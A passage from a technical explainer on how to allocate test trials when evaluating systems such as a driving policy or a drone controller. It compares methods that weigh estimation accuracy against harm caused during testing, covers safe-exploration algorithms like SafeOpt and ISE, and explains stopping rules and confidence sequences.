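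The first sum is the average reward per trial. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, then $\mu_i = 1-p_i$. The second sum is the total of the standard errors in all conditions, multiplied by $\sqrt n$ so that the best split doesn't depend on the length of the test. This objective suits a tester who wants to know the failure rate in every condition, since it ignores the operational profile.

With $\kappa=0$, only the standard errors count, and the best split gives each condition trials in proportion to $\sigma_i^{2/3}$. The driving policy's 400 trials then divide into 46, 95, 126 and 133, with about 114 expected failures and an average standard error of 3.2 points per condition. With $\kappa=0.9$, they divide into 295, 51, 31 and 23. Expected failures fall to 29, and the average standard error rises to 5.8 points.

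The tester doesn't know the $\mu_i$ or $\sigma_i$, and optimism, the usual bandit remedy, fails here because it can keep trials away from poorly known conditions instead of drawing trials to them. An optimistic tester assumes the most favourable values that the data allow, which for this score are a high reward and a low standard deviation. When a condition has had few trials, its standard deviation could still be near zero, so the optimistic tester treats the condition as nearly settled and gives it few trials, and its estimate never improves.

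Erraqabi and colleagues' algorithm, ForcingBalance, uses plain estimates and forces some exploration, much as GAFS-MAX does:

1. After $t$ trials, find the condition with the fewest. If it has had fewer than $\eta\sqrt t$, test it next.
2. Otherwise, compute the split that would maximise $f$ if the current estimates were correct.
3. Test the condition whose actual share of trials is furthest below its share in that split.

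With $\eta=1$, the value used in the experiments, the quota is almost the same as in GAFS-MAX. The last step, called tracking, matters because the score depends on the final shares of trials. Suppose three conditions have had 50%, 10% and 40% of the trials so far, and the estimated best shares are 50%, 40% and 10%. Drawing the next condition at random according to those shares would close the gap slowly, while tracking tests the second condition every time until it catches up.

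The regret is the shortfall in $f$ compared with the best split. It can be large while the algorithm is only exploring, which lasts at most 28 trials with four conditions and $\eta=1$. After that, the proven bound on regret falls as $n^{-1/4}$ and eventually as $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms. Because $f$ multiplies the errors by $\sqrt n$, the excess standard error falls as $1/n$ at the later rate. But the number of trials needed to reach that rate grows with the inverse eighth power of the smallest share in the best split. For the driving policy with $\kappa=0.9$, that share is 5.8%, so this factor alone exceeds 7 billion. The improvement in the simulations was gradual, and the bound is a poor predictor of when it happens.

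Erraqabi and colleagues also tried the algorithm on data from Treefrog Treasure, a mathematics game in which players jump through the right fraction on a number line. After a tutorial, 34,197 players had each received one of 64 versions of the first two number lines. The reward was how many number lines a player went on to solve. They used the means and variances from these data to simulate 25,000 more players.

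| Algorithm | Average reward, as a share of the best version's | Estimation error (scaled) | Average error in a version's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, which maximises reward | 97.1% | 11.0 | 8.6 places |
| ForcingBalance, $\kappa=0.95$ | 94.2% | 6.7 | 5.9 places |
| GAFS-MAX, adapted to average error | 91.8% | 5.9 | 5.1 places |
| Equal division | 91.7% | 5.9 | 5.3 places |

Compared with GAFS-MAX, ForcingBalance gained 2.4 points of reward and had a 14% larger error. UCB gained 5.3 points, but its error was 88% larger. The stakes were low, since even equal division gave players 92% of the best possible reward. A compromise could help much more when testing a driving policy that fails on 1% of clear-day trips and half of its trips in snow, but a badly chosen $\kappa$ could also do more damage.

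Better algorithms can't completely remove the trade-off between accuracy and harm. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves a lower bound showing that, in experiments that compare treatments, reducing cumulative regret increases the worst-case estimation error.

### A budget relative to a baseline

A tester who finds it hard to choose a penalty for each failure may find it easier to limit the expected number of failures. Minimising the variance with 400 trials and at most 34 expected failures gives the same split of trials as a penalty of 20 per failure, and a limit of 44 corresponds to a penalty of about 3. The looser limit raises the standard error only from 0.88 points with no limit to 0.89, because the first few failures can be avoided with little loss of accuracy.

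Wan and colleagues set the budget relative to a baseline policy that is already in use. Their method, SEPEC (safe exploration for policy evaluation and comparison), applies to policies that pick one action from a short list, like the airline agent described earlier. If action $a$ earns an average reward $r_a$ between 0 and 1, a policy $\pi$ has the value $V(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)r_a$. The data-collecting policy $\pi_e$ has to satisfy

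$$V(\pi_e)\ \ge\ (1-\epsilon)\,V(\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the baseline and $\epsilon$ is the fraction of its value that the tester is willing to lose.

A tester who knows nothing about the rewards can guarantee the constraint only by setting $\pi_e(a)\ge(1-\epsilon)\pi_0(a)$ for every action. If any action's probability were below this bound, that action might be the only one that ever succeeds, and the constraint would fail.

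In Wan and colleagues' example, the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the new policy takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both policies take the third action equally often, so it needs no trials. Without a safety limit, the best plan splits the trials evenly between the first two actions. The next table adds the limit, assuming that all three actions succeed equally often.

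| Tolerated loss $\epsilon$ | Smallest allowed shares | Best split | Trials needed, relative to no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.32, 0.08, 0.40 | 0.32, 0.28, 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.20, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 1 (no limit) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.0 |

With $\epsilon=0.2$, two-fifths of the trials use an action that gives no information about the comparison. The common alternative is to follow the new policy on 20% of trials and the baseline on the rest. This is also safe, but needs 2.3 times as many trials as the unlimited plan.

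Existing records can relax the limit. The tester uses them to compute a range of plausible rewards, and the constraint then has to hold only for rewards in that range. If the records showed that each action succeeds between 60% and 80% of the time, the even split between the first two actions would satisfy the constraint with $\epsilon=0.2$, and the tester would not need to try the third.

In the contextual version, a context $x$ might be a customer's complaint. Without records, the limit must hold in every context, $\pi_e(a\mid x)\ge(1-\epsilon)\pi_0(a\mid x)$, because all the successes might occur in a single context. The tester can therefore solve a small problem for each customer who arrives. With records, the tester can fall short of the limit in some contexts and make up for it in others, which improves accuracy but leaves some customers worse off.

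Wan and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations for each setting. SEPEC almost never broke its limit, and it was more accurate than the two other safe methods they tried. When the tolerated loss was very small, dividing trials evenly between the old and new policies was slightly more accurate than SEPEC but much riskier.

### When the most accurate policy does more harm

The same method can measure a single policy $\pi_1$. Let $\sigma_a^2$ be the variance of the outcome of action $a$, and let $m_a=r_a^2+\sigma_a^2$. The tester controls the part of the estimate's variance equal to $\sum_a\pi_1(a)^2m_a/\pi_e(a)$. This sum is smallest when $\pi_1(a)^2m_a/\pi_e(a)^2$ is the same for every action, so the best $\pi_e(a)$ is proportional to $\pi_1(a)\sqrt{m_a}$, as stated earlier.

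Wan and colleagues' text omits a square root. Without it, $\pi_e(a)$ is proportional to $\pi_1(a)m_a$ and the sum becomes $\sum_a\pi_1(a)m_a$. The tester would get the same value by following $\pi_1$ itself, so the whole gain disappears.

In the earlier airline example, offering refunds to 36% of customers instead of the agent's usual 10% shortened the test from 328 trials to 184. But refunds fail far more often than rebookings, so the shorter test is expected to produce about 18 failures instead of 11.

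*Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) presents SCOPE, a method that chooses a data-collecting policy to minimise the variance of the estimate while keeping the expected cost in each context to at most $(1+\epsilon)$ times that of running the policy under test. The policy under test always meets this limit, so a solution always exists, and its variance is never higher than that of testing the policy directly.

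On simulated grids with 1,000 states, a method that only reduced variance had 1.60 times the direct test's cost per run, while SCOPE with $\epsilon=0$ had 0.86 times that cost. To match the accuracy of a direct test with a total cost of 1,000, the variance-only method needed a total cost of 880 and SCOPE needed 425. On five simulated robots, SCOPE reduced the cost of reaching a given accuracy by 25% to 58%. SCOPE learns the costs and rewards from earlier data, and Chen and colleagues recommend the direct test when there is too little of this data.

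These savings depend on the cost being different from the outcome that the tester is measuring. Suppose both are failures, and action $a$ fails with probability $q_a$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Big(\sum_a\frac{\pi_1(a)^2q_a}{\pi_e(a)}\Big)\Big(\sum_a\pi_e(a)\,q_a\Big)\ \ge\ P^2,$$

where $P$ is the failure rate of the policy under test. If the second factor, the failure rate during testing, may not exceed $P$, then the first is at least $P$, its value in the direct test. A limit of $\epsilon=0$ therefore leaves no room for improvement. Applying the weights to successes instead of failures leaves a little room. In the airline example, offering refunds to 8.8% of customers would take 313 trials and about 10 failures.

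### A running budget

SEPEC fixes its plan before testing starts. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) updates its plan as results come in and requires the limit to hold throughout the test. After each trial $k$, the total expected safety value so far must be at least $(1-\alpha)k$ times the baseline's value per trial, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated loss.

For the driving policy, the safety value is the chance of success and the baseline is clear-day driving, which succeeds 99% of the time. With $\alpha=0.1$, the average success rate must stay above $0.9\times0.99=0.891$. Each clear-day trial adds 0.099 to a running balance and each rain trial adds 0.009. Each night trial subtracts 0.191 and each snow trial subtracts 0.391, so four clear-day trials offset one snow trial.

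SaVeR doesn't know the success rates, so it computes the balance from lower confidence bounds. It then works as follows:

1. If the balance is negative, run the baseline.
2. Otherwise, during the first $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ trials, explore to learn how safe each option is.
3. After that, test the option that is furthest behind its share under Neyman allocation, with upper bounds in place of the unknown standard deviations.

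Because the early confidence bounds are wide, the tester may have to count a first snow trial as a certain failure. That would lower the balance by 0.891, an amount that takes nine clear-day trials to build up. The printed rule also checks the balance before each trial without accounting for the trial itself, so one risky trial can push the balance below zero. A careful tester would first check that the balance covers the next trial.

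Such a limit may rule out the best unconstrained plan. Mukherjee and colleagues show this with three equally weighted actions, whose safety values are 0.5 for the baseline, $0.5+\alpha$ for a safer action and 0 for an unsafe one. The unsafe action has an outcome variance of 0.25 and the others 0.001, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unsafe action. Without a limit, about 89% of the trials should go to it. With $\alpha=0.25$, at most half can, and the other half must go to the safer action to stay within the limit. The squared error then stays about 70% above the unconstrained optimum no matter how long the test runs. The paper's own split gives the unsafe action three-eighths of the trials, which is less than the limit allows, but the conclusion is the same.

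To exclude such cases, the paper adds a tractability condition, which it states as a minimum number of trials. The derivation divides by a negative number without reversing the inequality, and with that corrected, a longer test doesn't help. What matters is the share of trials that the best plan gives to the unsafe action. If the baseline has safety value $C_1$ and the unsafe action $C_2$, that share can be at most

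$$\frac{\alpha}{1-C_2/C_1} .$$

For clear days and snow with $\alpha=0.1$, this limit is 20%, well above the 6% that Neyman allocation gives to snow. But failures in night trials count against the same balance. Over 400 trials, the Neyman plan exceeds that balance by about 8 failures, so $\alpha$ would have to be at least 0.12 to allow it.

Under their condition, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that SaVeR's regret is of order $n^{-3/2}$, ignoring logarithms. Regret here is the gap between SaVeR's error and an upper bound on the error of an oracle that knows the variances and obeys the same limit. It therefore includes the error added by not knowing the variances but excludes the accuracy lost to the limit itself, which can be of order $1/n$ and so much larger in a long test. In simulations with 11 actions and with film ratings for 30 actions, SaVeR had a lower error than SEPEC, which ran the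 safe action more often than the limit required.

### What an average limit allows

An average limit allows safer trials to offset riskier ones. Four clear-day trials and one in snow have an average failure probability of 10.8%, just under the driving example's 10.9% limit, although the snow trial has a 50% chance of failure. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure that adds up only the excesses over the limit, so trials below it can't offset those above it. By that measure, the clear-day trials contribute nothing and the snow trial counts as a violation of 0.391. The paper's algorithm still allows violations while it learns, but keeps their total small compared with the number of rounds.

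Even this measure uses average harm, which can hide a rare disaster. A trial with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 1,000 units of harm has the same expected harm as one that is certain to cause 1 unit. Suppose one in 200 of the driving policy's failures is a crash that the safety driver can't prevent. The Neyman plan has a 23% chance of at least one crash in 400 trials. A penalty of 20 per failure lowers this to 16%, and following the operational profile lowers it to 11%. A tester who can't accept any crash needs a limit on every trial, which none of these methods provides.

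### Who sets the price of harm?

All of these methods take the weight on harm, or the limit on it, as given. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) likewise treats the cost of each assignment as an input to its model, and mentions the financial cost of treatments in clinical trials as an example. A company can calculate this input from its own repair bills, but much of the harm from a road test falls on people who have no say in the test. Erraqabi and colleagues make the related point that students and patients rarely care about the research question and want a good outcome for themselves.

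The allocation depends on the square root of the penalty assigned to a failure, so changing the penalty has a limited effect. Raising it from 20 to 100 lowers the expected failures in 400 trials from 34 to 26 and raises the standard error from 0.94 to 1.04 points. People who disagree about the penalty by a factor of five may therefore still accept similar tests.

How strict a limit is depends on its wording and on the choice of baseline. If the baseline succeeds 99% of the time, a limit of losing at most 10% of its successes allows a failure rate of 10.9%, about eleven times the baseline's own. Allowing at most 10% more failures than the baseline, which is the form of limit SCOPE uses, caps the rate at 1.1%. With a baseline that fails on 10% of trips, the first limit would allow failures on 19%.

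Penalizing test failures very heavily can also shift harm from testing to deployment. The driving policy would have about 610 takeovers in 10,000 trips, so avoiding 18 failures during testing isn't worthwhile if the resulting estimate is too imprecise to justify keeping the car off the road at night.

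## Can a tester explore while avoiding unsafe conditions altogether?

A tester can limit the risk of every trial, not just the average harm, by testing only in conditions that earlier results show to be safe. In this approach, called safe-set exploration, the tester starts with a few conditions known to be safe and adds similar ones as evidence accumulates. The tester has to judge each new condition before trying it, so the approach relies on the assumption that similar conditions are similarly safe. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) point out in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* that safe exploration is impossible without such an assumption, for example if safety can change abruptly.

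### SafeOpt step by step

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind. It is designed to find the best setting of a device or therapy without trying a harmful one. One application was choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries. Someone testing a fixed policy isn't looking for a best condition, so they can leave out that part of the search.

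The rest of the algorithm needs a graded safety measure $f(x)$, such as the distance a drone keeps from a wall, and a limit $h$ that the measure must not fall below. It also needs a safe seed $S_0$, the conditions known to be safe at the start, and a Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance between conditions. A Gaussian process supplies a confidence interval from $l_t(x)$ to $u_t(x)$ for each condition. Each round then works as follows:

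1. Update the intervals, keeping only the overlap with earlier ones.
2. Add condition $x'$ to the safe set if some condition $x$ already in the set has $l_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between them.
3. Find the expanders, the safe conditions where a good enough result could enlarge the set. These are the conditions $x$ for which $u_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$ for at least one $x'$ outside the set.
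4. Run the next trial in the expander with the widest interval.
5. Stop when every expander's interval is narrower than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial takes place in a condition where $f(x)\ge h$. The set also keeps growing until it includes every condition the tester could reach from the seed by repeating step 2 with $f$ known to within $\epsilon$. No algorithm with the same precision and smoothness assumption can certify any condition beyond these.

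### Raising the wind speed in steps

Suppose a tester wants to know how much wind a drone's landing controller can handle. The tester runs landings in a wind tunnel at whole-number wind speeds in metres per second and records the smallest gap between the drone and the wall, which should be at least 20 cm. Speeds up to 2 m/s are safe, and the tester assumes that the average gap changes by at most 10 cm for each extra 1 m/s of wind.

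The tester doesn't know that the average gap at speed $v$ is $80-6v$ cm, which stays within the limit up to 10 m/s. Individual landings vary around the average with a standard deviation of 6 cm. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses the average at each speed, plus or minus two standard errors, instead of a Gaussian process. It also assumes that each observed average equals the true one.

| Speed tested | Trials at that speed | Average gap (cm) | Lower bound (cm) | Fastest speed certified |
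|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 9 | 68 | 64 | 6 m/s |
| 6 m/s | 9 | 44 | 40 | 8 m/s |
| 8 m/s | 9 | 32 | 28 | 8 m/s |
| 8 m/s | 36 | 32 | 30 | 9 m/s |
| 9 m/s | 10 | 26 | 22 | 9 m/s |

Near the limit, the steps get smaller and require more trials. Certifying 10 m/s would require a lower bound of 30 cm on the average gap at 9 m/s, but ten trials there are enough to show that the average is smaller, so exploration in full steps ends at 9 m/s. Half-steps would let the tester certify 9.5 m/s, but only after 144 trials at 9 m/s. *A Hough transform approach to safety-aware scalar field mapping using Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in mapping. If the confidence bounds hold, the method never certifies an unsafe point, but it may leave safe points near the boundary uncertified.

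Wind also fits the assumption that safety only gets worse as one factor increases. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) uses this assumption to locate the boundary of the safe region for every setting of the other factors. After $T$ trials, the safety measure at the estimated boundary is within $2\beta_T\sqrt{8\gamma_T/T}$ of the safety limit, where $\beta_T$ sets the width of the intervals and $\gamma_T$ is the information gain.

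### Why pass-or-fail results come too late

A tester who recorded only whether each landing kept the 20 cm gap would get almost no warning. With normally distributed variation, a landing breaks the limit 0.003% of the time at 6 m/s, 2.3% at 8 m/s, 16% at 9 m/s and 50% at 10 m/s. Nine landings at 8 m/s would all succeed 81% of the time, so that speed would usually look as safe as 2 m/s, even though the average gap shrinks from 68 cm at 2 m/s to 32 cm at 8 m/s.

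With pass-or-fail data, the first evidence of danger is usually an unsafe trial. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, 2015) uses a classifier to separate safe from unsafe regions and proves an upper bound on the probability of failure. But a classifier trained only on pass-or-fail labels can't detect that a safe region is becoming less safe until a trial fails.

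A graded measure warns of a failure only if it worsens before the failure happens. For example, the gap to the wall would not reveal a loose battery connector that cuts the power in one landing out of 1,000.

In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) applied safe-set exploration to a fixed policy, a controller that balances a pendulum upright, to learn which angles and speeds it could recover from. Their graded measure was the rate of change of a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that has to keep falling for the pendulum to return to upright. The seed was a range of angles up to 5 degrees, and the motor was too weak to recover from more than 30 degrees.

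After 100 measurements in simulation, the estimated region lay inside the true one. The engineers' model, which ignored friction and understated the mass by a third, had predicted a region that included unsafe states.

### A safe condition can still produce an unsafe trial

SafeOpt's guarantee covers the average outcome in a condition, not each trial. In the wind example, every speed tested has a safe average, but we would still expect about 2.4 of the 46 landings at 8 and 9 m/s (36 and 10 landings, respectively) to come within 20 cm of the wall.

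Zanette and colleagues address this in a safe variant of their level set method. It still picks the trial expected to enlarge the certified region most, but only from conditions where

$$\mu(x)-\gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma_n^2}>h .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the model's prediction and its standard deviation, $\sigma_n$ is the noise in a single trial, and $\gamma$ (1.96 in their test) sets the level of caution. In the wind example, this rule would never allow a test at 9 m/s, and it would allow one at 8 m/s only if the tester knew the average gap there to within a standard error of about 1.2 cm.

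Zanette and colleagues tested the rule on a height map of a volcano in Auckland, treating heights above 150 metres as safe. In ten runs of 40 measurements each, the algorithm explored down to about 160 metres and hardly ever measured near 150 metres. The noise had a standard deviation of less than 0.4 metres, so most of the ten-metre buffer came from the model's uncertainty about places it had not measured. They had also tuned the model on other points from the same map, which a tester entering unknown conditions usually can't do.

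The actual condition may also differ from the one the tester chose, as when a gust raises the tunnel's wind speed from 8 m/s to 9. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) allow a move only if every state it could plausibly lead to is safe. In the simplest version, the robot must also be able to return safely from all of those states, however its moves turn out. The researchers compared their method with an earlier one that ignores the randomness in moves.

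| Simulated task | Runs per method | Runs with a violation, earlier method | Runs with a violation, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crossing a grid, with only 35% of moves going as intended | 80 | 65% | 0% |
| Robot crossing continuous terrain | 425 | 49.8% | 6.8% |
| Robot arm pushing past containers of unknown weight | 55 | 50.9% | 0% or 3.6% |

The new method also reached its goal more often in all three tasks. For the arm, the safety measure depended mainly on how far a container tipped. When the method assumed more randomness, it had no violations, but its success rate fell from 82% to 76%.

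The robots' task was to reach a goal, not to estimate a failure rate, so the experiment shows only that the safety rule can work under randomness. Even then, zero violations in 80 runs is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 3.7%. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations on continuous terrain mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process.

### Choosing trials by information

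SafeOpt uses the Lipschitz constant both to certify conditions and to decide where to test. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, need no such constant. Their method, ISE, certifies a condition when the Gaussian process's own lower bound clears the limit. It then tests the safe condition $x$ whose result $y$ would reveal most about whether some other condition $z$ is safe:

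$$\max_{x\in S_n}\ \max_z\ \Big(H[\Psi(z)]-\mathbb E_y\,H[\Psi(z)\mid y]\Big).$$

$S_n$ is the current safe set, $\Psi(z)$ is 1 if $z$ is safe and 0 otherwise, and $H$ is entropy.

For example, suppose the model estimates that the average gap at 9 m/s is 6 cm above the limit, with an uncertainty of 10 cm. A trial at 8 m/s, where the uncertainty is 5 cm and the correlation with 9 m/s is 0.8, yields 0.11 bits of information about whether 9 m/s is safe. A trial at 3 m/s, where the uncertainty is the same but the correlation is 0.1, yields 0.002 bits. If individual landings at 8 m/s were twice as variable, a trial there would yield only 0.04 bits. SafeOpt's selection rule doesn't account for this noise because it uses only the width of the interval.

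Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with the exploration stage of StageOpt, an algorithm closely related to SafeOpt, on 100 random two-dimensional problems. ISE expanded the safe set at least as fast as StageOpt did with any Lipschitz constant they tried, and the violation rates were similar. StageOpt may find no expanders near the limit if the constant is too large, and it wastes trials deep inside the safe set if the constant is too small.

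But ISE did about as well as a simpler rule that also avoids the constant by using the Gaussian process to find expanders. ISE outperformed that rule mainly when noise differed between regions. ISE's exploration guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's. If the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually vanishes, but Bottero and colleagues don't prove that the set reaches every condition it could.

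### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

Suppose the drone's motors reach full power at 7 m/s, and beyond that the average gap shrinks by 30 cm per m/s. A tester who assumes it shrinks by at most 10 cm per m/s would still certify 8 m/s from the results at 6 m/s. The true average gap at 8 m/s is 8 cm, so the first trial there would probably be unsafe. Assuming 30 cm per m/s from the start would prevent this, but with steps of 1 m/s the safe set would stop at 5 m/s.

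ISE has a similar weakness, because its guarantee depends on the kernel and on a bound on the norm of $f$. Too low a bound can cause the safety violations mentioned earlier, and *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a bound makes the algorithm overly cautious. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the bound from data and proves that its algorithm is safe. Such a proof still needs assumptions about untested conditions, because trials inside the safe set can't rule out a sudden drop in safety outside it.

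The confidence intervals are another weak point. SafeOpt's original theorem sets their half-width at $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations, with $\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$, where $B$ bounds the squared norm. Even if the information gain $\gamma_t$ is only 1, the half-width is about 280 standard deviations by the 30th trial at 95% confidence. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* reports that implementations have replaced the proven value with a constant, usually 2, so the guarantee no longer holds.

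Bottero and colleagues also use 2 and explain that it limits the risk of each trial, not of the whole test. If 30 trials each had the smallest margin this rule allows and their errors were independent, the chance of entering at least one unsafe condition would be about 50%.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* offers two remedies. Real-β-SafeOpt uses newer proven intervals that are only slightly wider than those from the usual constants, but it still needs a valid bound on the norm. LoSBO bases safety entirely on a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise, which engineers can sometimes derive from physics. In the wind example, if noise never exceeded 18 cm, a single landing at 2 m/s with a gap of 68 cm would certify speeds up to 5 m/s as safe.

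### Conditions that have to stay unknown

Safe regions can also be disconnected. Suppose the drone shakes dangerously at 5 m/s, where the airflow matches its natural frequency, but flies well from 7 to 9 m/s. If the Lipschitz constant is right, a tester who starts at 2 m/s can never certify 7 m/s, because any result strong enough to do so would also certify 5 m/s. The tester needs a second safe seed on the far side, or another factor, such as the drone's load, that offers a safe way around. (The shaking also breaks the assumption that safety only gets worse as the wind rises.)

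If the tester has to pass through some conditions to reach others, the tester also needs a safe way back. The algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues enters a new state only if it can get there and return through states it has certified as safe.

A condition outside the final safe set may be unsafe, or it may be safe but unreachable from the conditions known to be safe. SafeOpt's smoothness assumption can't show that an untested condition is unsafe, because it always allows the safety margin to stay the same or grow. The tester should therefore report these conditions as unknown, not as reliable or unreliable. A model's predictions for them are extrapolations and should go in a separate column.

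Avoiding unsafe conditions altogether is a serious limitation because the conditions too dangerous to test are often the ones whose failure rates matter most. Suppose a tester of the driving policy refuses to enter any condition where the failure probability may exceed 15%, which rules out night and snow. Even with exact results for clear days and rain, the average failure rate could be anywhere from 2.7%, if the car never fails at night or in snow, to 12.7%, if it always does. The range is 10 percentage points wide because night and snow make up 10% of deployment, and more trials elsewhere won't narrow it. The failure rate in snow alone could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

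Leaving the unknown conditions out of the average would give 3.0%, about half the true 6.1%. The 3.0% would be correct only if the operator kept the car off the road at night and in snow.

### Slower trials, safety drivers and near misses

Testers can make dangerous conditions safer to test, but this usually changes what they measure.

Driving in snow at 30 km/h instead of 80 km/h cuts the energy of a crash by about 86%. The tester then learns the failure rate at 30 km/h, which is a different operating condition. If failures never become less likely as speed rises, this rate is a lower bound on the rate at 80 km/h. Slow trials can then show that full-speed driving in snow is unreliable, but they can't show that it is reliable. The tester can also treat low speed as a safe seed and increase the speed in steps, although the safe set may stop growing before it reaches 80 km/h. (Simulators avoid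 the physical risk altogether, but their failure rates may differ from those on the road.)

With a safety driver, the limit can apply to crashes instead of failures. If one in 200 failures leads to an unpreventable crash, as assumed earlier, the probability of a crash per trial is 0.15% at night and 0.25% in snow. A limit of 0.2% would then allow trials at night but not in snow.

The estimate becomes a takeover rate, which depends on the driver as well as the policy. A nervous driver takes over on trips that the car would have completed safely. If drivers take over on half of all snow trips and three-fifths of those takeovers are necessary, the policy alone would have failed on at least 30% of snow trips. The failure rate could be higher, because an unnecessary takeover also hides any failure that would have happened later in the trip.

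Near-miss measures replace a rare disaster with a more common warning sign. Zanette and colleagues used two in simulations, near mid-air collisions between aircraft and hard braking by cars. These events provide more data per trial, but turning their rate into a crash rate requires another number:

$$\Pr(\text{crash})=\Pr(\text{near miss})\times\Pr(\text{crash}\mid\text{near miss}),$$

where every crash counts as a near miss as well. The last factor can vary widely between conditions. Suppose a car brakes hard on 2% of trips on both dry and icy roads, and that this ends in a crash one time in 1,000 on dry roads but one time in 20 on ice. The near-miss rates are identical, yet crashes are 50 times as common on ice. To learn that factor for ice, the tester needs crash records from similar cars or some other evidence, since safe trials alone can't supply it.

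## When can testing stop, and what confidence can be stated?

A low estimation regret shows that a test plan came close to the best one, but it doesn't tell the tester when to stop. Baharav and colleagues object that someone assessing software wants to keep testing until they are 98% sure of knowing its reliability to within 1%, and that regret doesn't deliver this. In their approach, fixed-confidence estimation, the tester chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$ and an error probability $\delta$, and the algorithm determines the number of trials. For the average failure rate, it works as follows:

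1. Run an equal number of trials in every condition, and compute upper and lower bounds on each standard deviation $\sigma_i$.
2. Run a second batch that favours the conditions with large $\sigma_i$, and tighten the bounds.
3. Plan a final batch with $m_i$ trials in condition $i$, partly in equal shares and partly in proportion to $w_i$ times the lower bound on $\sigma_i$.
4. If the planned batch passes the stopping test below, run it and report its weighted failure rate. Otherwise, double the batch sizes and return to step 1.

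With $U_i$ as the upper bound on $\sigma_i$, the stopping test is

$$\sum_i\frac{w_i^2U_i^2}{m_i}+\frac{\epsilon}{3}\max_i\frac{w_i}{m_i}\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon^2}{8\log(8/\delta)} .$$

The sum is the largest plausible variance of the final estimate, and the other term on the left allows for outcomes that don't follow a bell curve. A condition without failures still has a positive $U_i$, so it can't look settled too early. The final estimate excludes all earlier trials. This wastes some data, but the tester fixes the size of the final batch before seeing any of its results, so those results can't influence when testing stops.

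For small $\epsilon$, the number of trials grows in proportion to $(\sum_i w_i\sigma_i)^2\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$. Baharav and colleagues prove that when outcomes are normally distributed, no fixed split of trials can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The constant affects how many trials are needed in practice. For the driving policy, a tester who knew the variances and used a normal approximation would need about 1,680 trials to be 98% sure that the estimated average was within one percentage point of the true average. The stopping test would require about 17,700 trials in its final batch alone, even with exact variances and Neyman's split. In their experiments, Baharav and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals than their proof requires.

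A tester who only needs to decide whether the average is above or below a limit can often stop much sooner. A variant of the algorithm for this question replaces $\epsilon$ with the distance to the limit. The driving policy's average of 6.1% is 3.9 points below a limit of 10%, so the leading term is about 15 times smaller than for a tolerance of one point.

### Stopping when the results look good

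An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the tester fixes the number of trials in advance. Suppose a tester hopes to announce that the failure probability in rain is below 10%, when in fact it is exactly 10%. Any one of these plans would justify the announcement with 95% confidence:

| Trials | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 | 89 | 103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

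A tester who commits to one plan makes the false announcement at most 5% of the time. Suppose instead that the tester runs 29 trials, continues to 46 if any of them fails, then to 61, and so on, stopping as soon as the results are good enough. The chance of a false announcement by the 103rd trial is then about 12%.

The chance of a false announcement keeps rising as testing continues. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) invokes the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that the error of an average will eventually exceed any fixed number of standard errors. A tester who never stopped would therefore be certain to make the false announcement eventually.

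Adaptive allocation can also make ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic, even when the total budget is fixed, because, as described earlier, underestimates tend to persist.

### Intervals that hold at every stopping time

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one after each trial, that satisfies

$$\Pr\left(p\in C_t\ \text{for all } t\right)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that a confidence sequence differs from an ordinary confidence interval because "for all $t$" is inside the probability, so the intervals are all right at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to the interval at the stopping time being right with probability at least $1-\alpha$ under every stopping rule based on the data. One such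 rule is to stop the first time the interval is wrong, so a method that meets the guarantee under every rule has probability at most $\alpha$ of ever being wrong.

The simplest construction, which *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses, gives each sample size its own small share of the error probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive a tighter formula. For outcomes between 0 and 1, it becomes

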